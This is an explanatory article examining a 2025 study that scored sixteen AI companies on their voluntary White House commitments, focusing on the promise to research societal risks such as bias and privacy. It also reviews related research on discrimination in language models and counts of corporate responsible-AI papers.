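# The 2025 Stanford assessment of AI companies' White House promise to research societal risks

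## The promise and the study that checked it

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen AI companies promised the White House that they would prioritize research on AI's societal risks, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and harm to children. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that the companies had kept this promise and seven others they made with it. The companies scored 55% on average on the research promise, and only Google scored 100%.

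The researchers based those percentages on four yes-or-no questions about each company, giving a point wherever the company's own public documents offered enough evidence of action. They did not count or grade the companies' papers on bias or privacy, so a company with a hundred papers on discrimination could, in principle, get the same score as a company with none.

### Eight commitments and sixteen signatories

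The signatories made eight commitments. They agreed to test their systems by attacking them before release (red-teaming), share information about risks with each other and with governments, and guard their model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy and run). They also agreed to reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-made sound and images, and publish what their systems can and cannot do. The seventh commitment is the research promise, to prioritize research on societal risks. The eighth is to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

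The companies signed in three rounds. President Biden brought the first seven to the White House on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA has an archived copy of that day's fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In September 2023 the White House announced eight more: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed alone in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence product.

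Some of the sixteen companies build the world's most powerful models, while others mostly sell chips, training data or business software. All of them made essentially the same eight promises.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the companies' commitments in three pages. The title of the seventh begins "Prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems" and gives two examples, "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination, and protecting privacy". The study's four tests come from the list of actions in the short text below the title, not from the title itself. The White House's fact sheets for the press made the promise a little stronger. In them, the companies also commit to rolling out AI that mitigates these dangers, so the promise covers products as well as research.

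Some of the eight commitments mention particular models, and those commitments cover only very powerful ones. In July 2023, that meant models more powerful than any then on the market. In September, the White House changed it to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. The seventh commitment doesn't mention particular models, so a signatory can't easily argue that its products fall outside it.

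### The standing of the promise

A company that ignored all eight commitments would face no penalty, and the White House set up no mechanism to monitor the companies' actions or report them to the public. On the day of the first signing, the Associated Press pointed out in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that the commitments left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

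The Biden administration called the commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and in September 2023 described them as a bridge to government action. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

Wang and colleagues describe what can go wrong with an arrangement like this. A company can say it is taking part and then do nothing. It can act on only part of the promise, or act in ways that outsiders cannot check. The announcement itself can also leave the public thinking that a lot is happening.

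The regulations did not arrive when the Biden White House had hoped. In 2025, the new administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, which had been the next step in the plan. Wang and colleagues note that it did not undo the voluntary commitments.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a second voluntary accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and create a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text allows for the steps to become law later. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach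 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it a stopgap while Congress remains at an impasse and adds that the White House announced no means of enforcement.

Five of those six companies had also signed the 2023 commitments (xAI had not). But the steps these reporters describe are about keeping control of powerful models and do not include research on bias or privacy, so there is little reason to read the accord as a replacement for the seventh commitment. That commitment probably still stands in late 2026, since the companies tied its end to regulation and Congress has not enacted any. This is somewhat open to argument, because the 2023 document does not specify whose regulations would count, and a company with customers in Europe might say that the EU's AI Act already covers some of the same issues.

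### The authors and the versions

Jennifer Wang was at Brown University when the study came out, Kayla Huang at Harvard, and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani at Stanford. Klyman and Bommasani had worked together on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on 100 indicators of how open they are about their models. The new study's method comes from that index. In their acknowledgments, Wang and colleagues state that Klyman finished the work before taking a job in government, and that the study is unrelated to Bommasani's part in the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act.

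A year after the first signing, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done to keep their commitments, and six answered. The later Stanford study covers all sixteen companies and relies on their published documents instead of replies to a journalist.

The paper has several versions, and some of their numbers differ. Wang and colleagues posted the first on the preprint server arXiv on 11 August 2025 and a revision on 24 September. A shorter text appeared on 15 October in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). The AIES paper gives no average for the seventh commitment, so the 55% comes from the preprint.

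The average score across all eight commitments also varies slightly between versions. It is 52.3% in one text of the preprint, 53.3% in the body of the AIES paper, and 54% in that paper's abstract. The first two figures differ by five of the 480 points available to the companies combined, which matters little for the overall picture but is a reason not to rely on small differences between companies.

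### From a promise to a score

The White House commitments don't specify when a company has done enough, so the researchers broke the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators in the White House's own words. Each commitment has between two and seven indicators. The seventh has four, on trust and safety teams, AI safety research, privacy and children. Scoring sixteen companies on all 30 indicators required 480 decisions, 64 of them on the seventh commitment.

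Every indicator has a criterion, a written rule about what evidence earns the point. Wang and colleagues developed these rules as they went, clarifying them when the scorers disagreed. That probably made the final scores more consistent. It also means they did not settle all the rules before they saw the evidence.

The researchers chose yes-or-no scoring because it depends less on the scorer's judgment than, say, a scale from one to five, but they concede that it loses information. The loss is large for research, where a company with a single adequate program and a company with a whole department both earn one point.

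The search for evidence began by hand. For each company the researchers collected the main documents about its generative AI:

- blog posts, press releases and transparency reports
- research papers, technical reports, model cards (short fact sheets about a model) and developer documentation
- product policies and safety frameworks

Research papers were thus part of the evidence, but only as possible grounds for a point.

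Next they ran an automated search through Perplexity, an AI search service. For each company and indicator, a script prompted Perplexity to list, with links, what the company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit the indicator. The researchers then opened the links and judged whether the documents were relevant. Perplexity supplemented the manual search and did no scoring.

The starting date in that question is six months before the first companies signed in July 2023, so work done before the promise could also count as evidence. A point therefore shows that a company did something that fits the promise, but not that it did so because of the promise. The authors complain that the public cannot tell the two apart.

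The researchers counted only information that a company had deliberately published about itself. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, arguing that this is fairer because each company then controls its own score through what it chooses to publish. They also ignored new company information released after 31 December 2024. By then, fifteen of the signatories had had at least 15 months to act and write about it, while Apple had had about five.

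Two authors then scored all 480 pairs independently, each giving a source and a quotation for every decision. Where they differed, all four authors discussed the case until they agreed on a score. They released the scores and justifications, along with the search scripts and the sources they had compiled, so readers can check the evidence behind each score.

### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence, either because the documents they found fell short of the criterion or because they found no relevant documents. A company that scored zero may still have done some work.

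A search like this might miss real work for several reasons. Companies remove old pages from their websites or make them hard to find. They may not be free to publish some of the information they share with a government or another company. Most importantly, only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, requires the signatories to publish anything, so a company could fully keep the seventh without writing about it. Wang and colleagues accept this, but reply that it is still fair to judge companies on their disclosures because the promises were so public and the companies say they favor transparency. That is a reasonable defense of assessing disclosures, but a score of zero still isn't evidence that a company broke its promise.

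The points companies did earn rest on what the companies wrote about themselves, which is also a weakness. The researchers were deliberately generous on the vaguest indicators, including the seventh commitment's, and gave credit for constructive steps even when the same company was doing something else that worked against them. A company may therefore have scored zero despite good work or one despite bad practice, and the totals don't show which happens more often.

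### How often the two scorers agreed

Before any discussion, the two scorers gave the same answer in 363 of the 480 cases, or 75.6%, which the authors call substantial agreement. With only two possible answers, two people will often agree by chance, so it helps to work out how often.

Suppose, for illustration, that both scorers ignored the evidence and each gave the point about 53% of the time, roughly the share of points in the final scores. They would both give the point in 0.53 × 0.53, or about 28%, of cases and both withhold it in 0.47 × 0.47, or about 22%. They would therefore agree in about 50% of cases by chance alone.

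The two scorers agreed about 25 percentage points more often than chance would predict, out of a possible 50 or so. Dividing the first number by the second gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.51, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A common rule of thumb labels values between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate". The result doesn't depend much on the assumption that both scorers gave the point equally often. If one had given it 60% of the time and the other 46%, kappa would be about 0.52.

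Two careful people working from the same documents gave different answers in 117 cases, almost a quarter of the total. All four authors discussed and settled those cases, which surely improved the final scores, but another team of four might have settled some of them differently.

The study gives no agreement rate for the seventh commitment alone. At the overall rate, the scorers would have disagreed on about 16 of its 64 decisions. The number could well be higher, because the authors cite unclear wording as a core source of disagreement and the seventh commitment as the clearest example of it. Each company has only four indicators, so reversing one decision would change its score on the commitment by 25 percentage points.

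## How one promise became four yes-or-no tests

The text below the title of the White House's seventh commitment, which gave the scorers trouble, is two sentences long. In the first, the companies "recognize the importance of avoiding harmful biases" and discrimination by AI systems. In the second, they "commit generally to" five things: empowering trust and safety teams (the staff who find and act on abuse and harm in a company's products), advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children, and working to manage AI's risks proactively so that people can enjoy its benefits.

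So the promise mentions bias in what the companies recognize, but not in what they commit to do. The difference matters because a company can recognize the importance of a problem without promising to do anything about it. The eight companies that joined in September 2023 agreed to the same two sentences in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023).

Some of the other commitments have the same structure. In the sixth, the companies acknowledge that users should understand what AI systems can and cannot do, then commit to publishing reports on those capabilities and limits. The two sentences of the seventh are much less closely connected, since none of the listed actions mentions bias. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards*, a law firm's summary from July 2023, joins them with "Therefore", as if the five actions were the way to avoid bias. The original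 does not include that word, though the drafters may well have intended that meaning.

Wang and colleagues describe the White House commitments as a mixture of specific actions and more general explanation of why those actions benefit the public. They took their four indicators from the list of actions. On that reading, the sentence on bias is explanation and contains nothing to score.

The fifth action, managing AI's risks proactively, got no indicator of its own. The study's table of criteria includes those words in the source text for the child protection indicator, but the criterion itself is only about children. The researchers do not explain the omission. It would have been hard to write a useful yes-or-no test for something so broad, since almost any safety work would pass.

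### What earns each point

For the trust and safety indicator, a company must have "an explicitly mentioned trust and safety team". It must also give the team "sufficient resources and authority to monitor and address potential risks", such as bias and misinformation. (The main text of the paper has a slightly easier version, in which either resources or authority could be enough.)

Google passed because its trust and safety team carries out ethics reviews and impact assessments before products launch. Microsoft has a responsible AI council but failed because the researchers found no evidence that it empowers a trust and safety team. The researchers don't seem to have required that exact name, since Inflection earned the point for a "safety team" with the authority to block malicious actors.

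A company passes the AI safety research indicator if it "produces research or develops research tools to implement safeguards and conduct safety evaluations". Scale AI passed with a benchmark called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which tests models for knowledge that could help someone build such weapons. Inflection belonged to an industry working group on AI safety but failed because it gave no evidence of contributing to the group.

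This is the only one of the four criteria that requires research or research tools. A company could score 75% on a promise to prioritize research by meeting the other three, without doing any research. Even on this criterion, the researchers sometimes defined research loosely. They gave OpenAI its point for the Preparedness Framework, a company policy for handling dangerous capabilities.

The privacy criterion is narrower than its name suggests. A company's efforts must concern privacy risks from "prompt-conditioned LM generation and/or the storage of user data", meaning what a language model writes in response to a prompt or the information a company keeps about its users. Taken literally, that excludes much of what people worry about, such as the use of AI for surveillance.

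Salesforce passed with its Einstein Trust Layer, which reduces the personal information in prompts that reach a language model. Nvidia failed because the researchers found no public sign that it was taking concrete steps on privacy.

The privacy rule is worded almost the same as the justification for Salesforce's point, so the researchers may have written the rule with Salesforce in mind. They did not apply it very strictly elsewhere. Palantir passed for having a privacy and civil liberties engineering team and publishing a series about its approach to privacy, and the justification for its point mentions neither model output nor stored data.

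The child protection criterion has two parts. The company works with organizations such as Thorn, a nonprofit that develops technology against child sexual abuse, or the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children to combat child sexual abuse material. It also designs AI services and releases tools that make AI harder to misuse for child exploitation.

Amazon's work with Thorn on the design of its generative AI services meets both parts of the test. In practice, meeting one part was often enough. Google and Stability AI passed because of their partnerships, and Adobe passed because it uses software that detects known abuse images. Apple got no point because the researchers found no relevant evidence.

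This criterion also expressly excludes paying for outside research on CSAM. There is a case for that, since a donation to a university doesn't make a company's own products safer. But it is a bit odd to exclude this research into a societal risk when the commitment's title promises research.

### Why research on bias earns nothing

Of the two examples in the commitment's title, privacy is also in the list of actions, so it got an indicator. Bias is not and did not, which leads to an objection to using the score as a measure of the promise:

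1. The companies promised to prioritize research on societal risks, including research on avoiding bias and discrimination.
2. None of the four indicators is a test for research on bias or discrimination.
3. A company can raise its score on this commitment only through those four indicators.
4. Research on bias therefore earns a company nothing here, unless the scorers accept it as something else.

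The fact sheet that the White House gave the press supports the first premise. In AGORA's copy, the companies "commit to prioritizing research" on societal risks, with bias and discrimination as the first example. This makes it hard to argue that the title is only a label and that the two sentences below it are the real promise. The third premise describes how the scoring works.

The second premise depends on how much "AI safety research" covers. Measuring a model's bias is a kind of evaluation, and reducing that bias is a kind of safeguard. If the criterion is read generously, research on bias could earn the safety research point, and the objection would be much weaker.

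The researchers found that Adobe does research on fairness, citing a 2024 survey by Gallegos and colleagues of bias and fairness in large language models. They gave the company no point for this because they do not consider fairness research to be AI safety research. Adobe's only point on the commitment was for child protection, so one more would have doubled its score from 25% to 50%.

Apple, by contrast, earned the safety research point for publishing "a number of papers on AI safety". The one paper Wang and colleagues cite for this, by Cuadros and colleagues, is about reducing toxic text (roughly, insulting, hateful or threatening text) from language models by damping the activity of particular neurons. It is not obvious why reducing toxicity should count as safety research when reducing bias does not.

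The researchers turned Adobe down because of the subject of its research. They could have defended the decision instead by pointing out that Apple's paper presents a technique, which fits the words "implement safeguards" better than a survey of other people's work does.

Their treatment of Cohere makes the distinction harder to defend. One indicator for the sixth commitment covers publishing safety evaluations and requires tests for severe dangers, such as chemical or nuclear weapons and risks to children, "and not just model toxicity and bias". Cohere had tested its model for toxicity and bias and did not receive the point. The researchers treated both topics as too mild to count there, but under the seventh commitment they accepted a paper on toxicity and rejected one on bias.

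Apple, which had a paper on toxicity, received the point that came closest to rewarding research on bias, while Adobe, which had a paper on bias, did not. The second premise therefore seems to hold. This doesn't show that Apple did less to deserve the point than Adobe, because Apple had other papers that the researchers may have had in mind.

### Two replies

One reply is that the researchers only followed the text, which does not include research on bias in its list of actions. If the White House had wanted companies to study discrimination, it could have listed that.

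The White House document also gives some support to the decision on Adobe. Its first commitment, on red-teaming, lists interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its output) and making systems more robust against misuse as its two examples of AI safety research, leaving out bias.

But the same passage can also be read to mean that research that helps a company find bias in its models is AI safety research. The passage lists bias and discrimination, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks, among the things companies should look for when they red-team, and the safety research is meant "to support these efforts".

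A bigger problem with the argument from the wording is that the title is part of the wording too. Wang and colleagues quote text from a commitment's title as their source for six of the 30 indicators, including those on internal red-teaming and on reporting what a model can do. They could have done the same with the seventh commitment and asked whether the company does research on avoiding bias and discrimination. That question would have been no vaguer than asking whether the company takes steps to protect children, and probably easier to check, because companies publish their research.

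The other reply, that the study counts bias under different commitments, is true but only partly answers the objection. One red-teaming indicator includes bias and discrimination, but a company must cover every risk on the White House's list to earn the point. Amazon described red-teaming its models for fairness, among other things, and got no point because there was no evidence that it had tested whether the models could copy themselves or what they might do with outside tools.

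The sixth commitment has a more direct test. A company gets a point if its public reports describe its model's effects on "societal risks, such as fairness and bias". Cohere passed by publishing results on BOLD, a dataset for measuring bias and toxicity in generated text. Meta failed because the documentation for its Llama 3.3 model covered cybersecurity, child safety and weapons but not fairness or bias.

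OpenAI passed, and the note justifying that decision mentions weapons risks and the effects of AI on different occupations, but not bias. The researchers may have seen other evidence and left it out. As written, the note is hard to reconcile with the decision on Meta.

These indicators also differ from the promise in the seventh commitment because they cover whether a company tests its own models for bias and publishes what it finds. A company could do both with a standard dataset and never try to work out where the bias comes from or how to remove it. The points count toward the scores for red-teaming and public reporting, so they don't affect the 55% average for the research promise.

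The objection is therefore valid, at least for the seventh commitment's score. The White House deserves much of the blame because it put research on bias in the commitment's title and then left it out of the list of actions. But the researchers could have filled that gap and did not.

### Points for good steps, whatever else a company does

Because the text gave so little guidance, the researchers settled for what they call "the minimum viable standard for public accountability". A company kept its point even if its other actions worked against the same goal.

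Wang and colleagues give Meta as an example. It earned the child protection point for working with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children against child sexual abuse material. Meta kept the point even though its platforms use end-to-end encryption, which they note prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation because only the sender and the recipient can read a message.

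They explain that they wanted a consistent baseline for all sixteen companies. Meta's case also shows how messy it would be to deduct points for harmful conduct. Encryption makes abuse harder to find, but it protects other users' privacy, which is another of the four indicators. A scorer who took away Meta's child protection point because of encryption would have to consider giving Meta credit for privacy on the same grounds. (Its actual privacy point was for a guide to privacy in generative AI and for enlarging its privacy teams.) Scorers would also need some way to learn about harmful conduct, which companies seldom publicize, and the study's evidence came only from the companies.

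The rule is reasonable, but it limits what a point shows. Meta's point is evidence that it took some steps against child abuse material, not that children are safer, on balance, because of what Meta does. Fortune reported in *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) that at least eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over alleged harms to children, among other things. OpenAI had also earned the child protection point, and under the study's rule it would keep that point even if harms of that kind were proven.

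Those lawsuits are largely about what happens when teenagers talk to a chatbot, which is a different problem from CSAM. The researchers themselves note that protecting children could mean preventing a model from generating abuse material or monitoring how young children use language models. Their criterion covers only the first, so a company that put all its effort into the second would probably have scored zero.

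### The authors' verdict and recommendations

Wang and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They name the seventh commitment as the clearest example of vague wording and call all four of its indicators "exceptionally broad and difficult to judge". Because the wording is vague and a company's conduct as a whole is hard to judge, they question "whether such high-level commitments are meaningful". Their doubts about a promise they had just scored for sixteen companies are a good reason not to treat its percentages as precise measurements.

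They make three recommendations for future commitments, and the seventh would have benefited from all of them.

First, a commitment should be precise, setting out a specific goal and the evidence that would be enough to show a company has met it. The details could go in an appendix to keep the main text readable for the public. For research on bias, a precise promise might have been to publish, within a year, a study of discrimination by the company's own models, though companies might have been slower to sign that.

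The second is to target commitments at particular companies or companies with a particular role in the industry. Protecting children presumably means something different for Palantir, which mostly sells software to governments and businesses, than for OpenAI, which runs a chatbot for the general public. The researchers cite the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse as a better model, since Meta and Microsoft have different duties there because they run different platforms.

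The last is to make commitments publicly verifiable. A company could, for instance, publish a report six months after signing that lists what it did about each commitment. The researchers would like these reports to show whether the company changed its behavior or would have done the same things anyway. That is the right question to ask, but a company's own report is not the most reliable source for the answer.

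Several signatories had already published accounts of how they were keeping their promises, and the researchers did not always agree with them. Salesforce, for example, took credit for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, but did not say that the program covered its AI systems. The researchers were more impressed by Anthropic's web page, which listed its voluntary commitments and matched them with what it had done. They recommended that all major AI companies do something similar, but said the page did not prove that Anthropic had met their standards or the White House's.

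In March 2025, five months before that praise was published, a watchdog group called the Midas Project found that Anthropic had deleted the White House commitments from its website, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, responded that the company still intended to honor its voluntary commitments. The study's passage about the page does not mention the deletion.

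Anthropic still maintains a page of this kind, which it last updated on 23 July 2026. The page is now arranged by subject, and most subjects end with a line listing the related commitments. These include a G7 code of conduct, pledges from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and the White House's commitments on image-based sexual abuse, but not the 2023 White House commitments on AI. The page mentions Anthropic's research on discriminatory model outputs, which is the sort of work the seventh commitment's title describes, but links it to the G7 code and a Seoul pledge.

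## Other evidence on the companies' research into bias and privacy

Anthropic and OpenAI both published research on discrimination by their own models after signing the White House commitments and before the study's cut-off date. The seventh commitment's title covers this kind of work, but its four indicators don't require it, so the research is an example of what the scores leave out.

### Two papers on discrimination

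*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Anthropic's Claude 2.0 treated people differently because of their age, race or gender. The researchers used a language model to write questions about decisions that someone might hand to an AI, such as whether to approve a mortgage, grant parole or make a job offer. They checked 96 of these by hand and kept 70. In each one, "yes" was the good outcome for the person concerned.

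The researchers then filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which made 9 × 3 × 5 × 70 = 9,450 questions. For each question, they recorded the probability Claude gave to "yes" and converted it into log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of "yes" and the chance of "no". A group's discrimination score is the average difference between its log odds and those of a 60-year-old white man. If the man had a 50% chance of a "yes", a score of 1 would mean a chance of about 73% for someone in the other group.

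Claude 2.0 favored women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and disfavored people over 60. The effects of race and gender were much smaller when the question suggested them only through a name, and the difference for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Simple additions to the prompt, such as a statement that discrimination is illegal, removed most of the differences, both favorable and unfavorable.

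The decisions were hypothetical, and Anthropic doesn't permit customers to automate the high-risk ones, so the results don't show that Claude led to anyone being denied a mortgage. The researchers released their questions, so anyone can run the same test on another model.

OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) examines bias affecting the person using the chatbot. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, and the researchers tested whether the name changes the answers. They took the first messages of real chats and generated replies as if people with different names had sent them. A language model then compared the replies in pairs to identify harmful stereotypes, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor.

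ChatGPT can answer the same message differently each time, so some of these pairs will occur by chance. The researchers therefore also counted the reverse cases, in which John gets the nursing advice, and took the difference between the two rates.

They tested six models on millions of chats and found no significant difference in answer quality between genders or races. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs overall, but the rate varied widely by task. When users asked for a story, it was above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model named in these results. The other models stayed below 1% on every task.

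Outsiders can't reproduce these numbers because the chats are private. The language model's judgments also matched people's judgments less closely on race than on gender, so the findings on race are weaker. Still, both companies developed a new method and tested what reduces the bias, which is more than testing a model on a standard dataset and publishing the result.

### A trial fifth test

Wang and colleagues had no indicator for publishing research on bias or discrimination. If they had added one as a fifth indicator for the seventh commitment, and given the point for any suitable paper from 2023 or 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI would have passed with the two papers above. Adobe would have passed with the survey of bias in language models, for which it received no credit under AI safety research.

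| Company | Four indicators | With the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Anthropic | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| OpenAI | 3 of 4 (75%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |

The companies with the lowest scores gain the most, because one more point raises their percentage more. A company that failed the new test would score lower. Google, which has all four existing points, would drop from 100% to 80% if it had no such paper, though it is unlikely to have none.

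A fifth indicator could raise or lower the average. The study's 55% comes to 35 of the 64 available points, and a fifth indicator would increase the total available to 80. The average would fall to 38 out of 80, or about 48%, if only these three companies passed the new indicator, and rise to 64% if all sixteen did. At least nine would have to pass to keep the average from falling.

Adobe's result would also depend on how a fifth indicator was worded. A survey summarizes other people's research, so a test that required original experiments would probably exclude it. Adobe would then have one point out of five, or 20%, instead of 40%.

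Even then, a yes-or-no test couldn't show whether a company *prioritizes* this research, as it promised to. Counting papers is a better way to judge that.

### Counting papers since 2020

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counts papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It covers five of the sixteen signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. Most of the team work at the AI Disclosures Project, and they use the results to argue that outside researchers should get more access to company data.

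The researchers began with papers whose titles or abstracts contained terms such as "language model", and added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They kept the papers that contained at least one word from a list that included "safety", "bias" and "privacy", then used an OpenAI model to remove those that weren't about safety or reliability. That left 1,178 papers, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. The model then put each paper into one of eight categories based on its title and abstract.

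Many papers have authors at several institutions, so the researchers split the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper. By that measure, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers, compared with 12% of the universities'.

The companies devoted a slightly larger share of their papers to safety in this broad sense, but they concentrated on alignment (getting models to behave as people intend) and on testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' attention to bias had waned, and even wrote that ethics and bias research "now only receives attention from academic researchers".

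That claim is too strong, because OpenAI published its paper on users' names in October 2024, well within the period the assessment covered. The assessment's method may explain part of the problem, because each paper could go into only one category. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination* could reasonably go under either bias or testing, and if the model chose testing, the paper would not be counted as bias research.

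The researchers chart the counts for each category but give no percentage for bias or privacy in their text. A percentage for privacy would be hard to interpret anyway, because they combine it with security. That category includes work on stopping attackers from manipulating a model or stealing its weights, which has little to do with users' personal information. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, stands out for its research in this category, and Strauss and colleagues suggest this is because Google needs secure cloud services to sell its AI.

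They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with particular uses of AI. One group of words covered hiring, recruitment, advertising and marketing. Hiring is an obvious place to look for discrimination. After splitting the credit, they found five company papers in this group and sixteen from the universities. The universities had only 2.3 papers for every company paper in the whole sample, so the gap looks real, but with so few papers it could easily be smaller or larger than it seems.

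The sample makes it difficult to tell whether the companies kept their promise. Only about 20 of the 63 months it covers came after the first companies signed. Google also accounts for almost two-thirds of the companies' generative AI papers, so a trend in the combined figures could be mostly a trend at Google.

Google's total output of these papers also fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that the company may be withholding research for competitive reasons. A drop in its published work on bias might therefore mean that Google was doing less research on bias, or that it was publishing less of its research overall.

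### The record before the promise

*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) provides a useful baseline from an earlier and much larger count. It covers peer-reviewed papers from 2010 to 2022 and defines "responsible AI" research as work on AI's ethical and social implications, which is close to what the seventh commitment calls societal risks. Of 519 companies that held an AI patent and had published AI research, only 34.5% had published any responsible AI research.

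To find the relevant papers, the researchers trained two classifiers on examples from conferences and journals. One used the abstract and counted for 70% of the decision, and the other used the title and the name of the journal or conference and counted for 30%. When the researchers checked 500 results by hand, 92.4% were correct.

That figure is limited evidence of the classifier's reliability, because responsible AI papers are rare. A classifier can be right about nearly all the irrelevant papers and still do badly on the relevant ones. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the work with a list of keywords and then with Google's Gemini model, which lends some support to their findings.

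The leading companies devoted a smaller share of their published AI research to responsible AI than the leading universities did. But the signatories IBM, Google and Microsoft published responsible AI research at rates comparable to those of elite universities. Among the 50 most-cited papers from three leading conferences on the subject, ten had authors at Google and nine had authors at Microsoft.

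All three companies would very probably pass the trial fifth test, although the data end just before 2023, when the study's search for evidence begins. The companies were also doing this research before anyone asked them to promise it, which makes it harder to credit the White House with whatever they published later.

Bias, algorithmic fairness and systems that can explain their decisions were among the main subjects of the companies' papers in this period. Both companies and universities worked on privacy. The companies wrote less about human rights and general ethical questions. This part of the analysis used only papers written entirely by company researchers (391) or entirely by university researchers (10,408), so bias could be a main subject for the companies and still account for a small number of papers.

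Strauss and colleagues, by contrast, report that companies have largely turned away from research on bias. The two accounts could both be right. Ahmed and colleagues covered all kinds of AI up to 2022, while Strauss and colleagues covered mainly language models, through a period when companies were rushing to sell them. The companies' interest in bias probably did decline relative to their other work, but the two teams used such different samples and categories that the difference between their results is not a reliable measure of that decline.

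### What a count leaves out

Ahmed and colleagues counted only peer-reviewed papers, so they left out unpublished work and research that a company only posts on its website. They suspect that companies publish their better papers and withhold the others, which would make the companies' research look better than it is.

Citations are a rough guide to a paper's quality. In Strauss and colleagues' data, OpenAI's generative AI papers averaged 278 citations, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. But a paper on bias can be cited hundreds of times without leading to a change in any product.

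Ahmed and colleagues tried to use patents to measure how responsible AI research affects products. They examined more than 32 million citations from US patents to research papers and found that companies' patents rarely cite this research. This suggests that the research has little effect on products, but the evidence is limited because a company that retrains a model to make it less biased has no particular reason to patent the change.

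Work that would not be counted as bias research may have done more to reduce bias in AI products than most papers on the subject. In OpenAI's own research, Eloundou and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards a model for preferred answers. OpenAI uses this training to improve its models generally, and on the models and tasks they tested, bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller afterward.

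*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 papers that study more directly what happens inside companies. Most of this research relies on interviews or workshops with the people who do the work, and much less of it uses observation or experiments. Interviews and workshops can reveal work that is never published in a journal, but readers have to depend on what employees choose to say.

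### What the companies said a year later

In July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä collected replies for MIT Technology Review from every original signatory except Inflection, but these also relied on the companies' own word. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence that the companies had invested in safety research, red-teaming and watermarking, but less sign of progress on sharing information and reporting to the public.

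Wang and colleagues say that their results largely agree with Heikkilä's, but point out that the companies' replies were brief. Companies can mention unpublished work in a reply, which is an advantage over the study's method. But replies are also easy to write, and a journalist can't readily check them.

Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan who works on AI and social justice, saw some good practices in how companies treated their own products. But Hickok judged the companies "nowhere near where we need them to be" on governance and the protection of rights, as quoted in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Tech companies nowhere near developing safe and trustworthy AI*.

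Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported similar views. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, said that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, though often weakly. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, complained that the companies disclosed too little for anyone to track their compliance. Their examples were red-teaming and rewards for reporting flaws, so their comments provide little evidence about the companies' research on bias or privacy.

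Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected to the promise when the companies made it in 2023. In the institute's *Top tech firms commit to AI safeguards*, Kak says the companies promised to "research" privacy and bias even though "robust bodies of research" on both already exist. If that's right, a company could fully keep the seventh commitment and add little research that was needed.

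Kak is right that a promise to study a problem is weaker than a promise to fix it, but companies can do some research that nobody else can. Eloundou and colleagues needed real messages from ChatGPT users to find out how often stereotypes appear in ordinary use, and a university can't get that many. Strauss and colleagues make the same point about data on products already in use, and add that companies have little incentive to publish evidence of harm from those data. A promise to do that research and publish it would have been useful.

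### Bias research after the cut-off date

In 2025, soon after the cut-off date, the Trump administration was rolling back policies meant to protect people from discrimination by AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Defend the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI*. More than 200 researchers responded with an open letter affirming that AI can worsen bias and discrimination and calling on governments to set rules.

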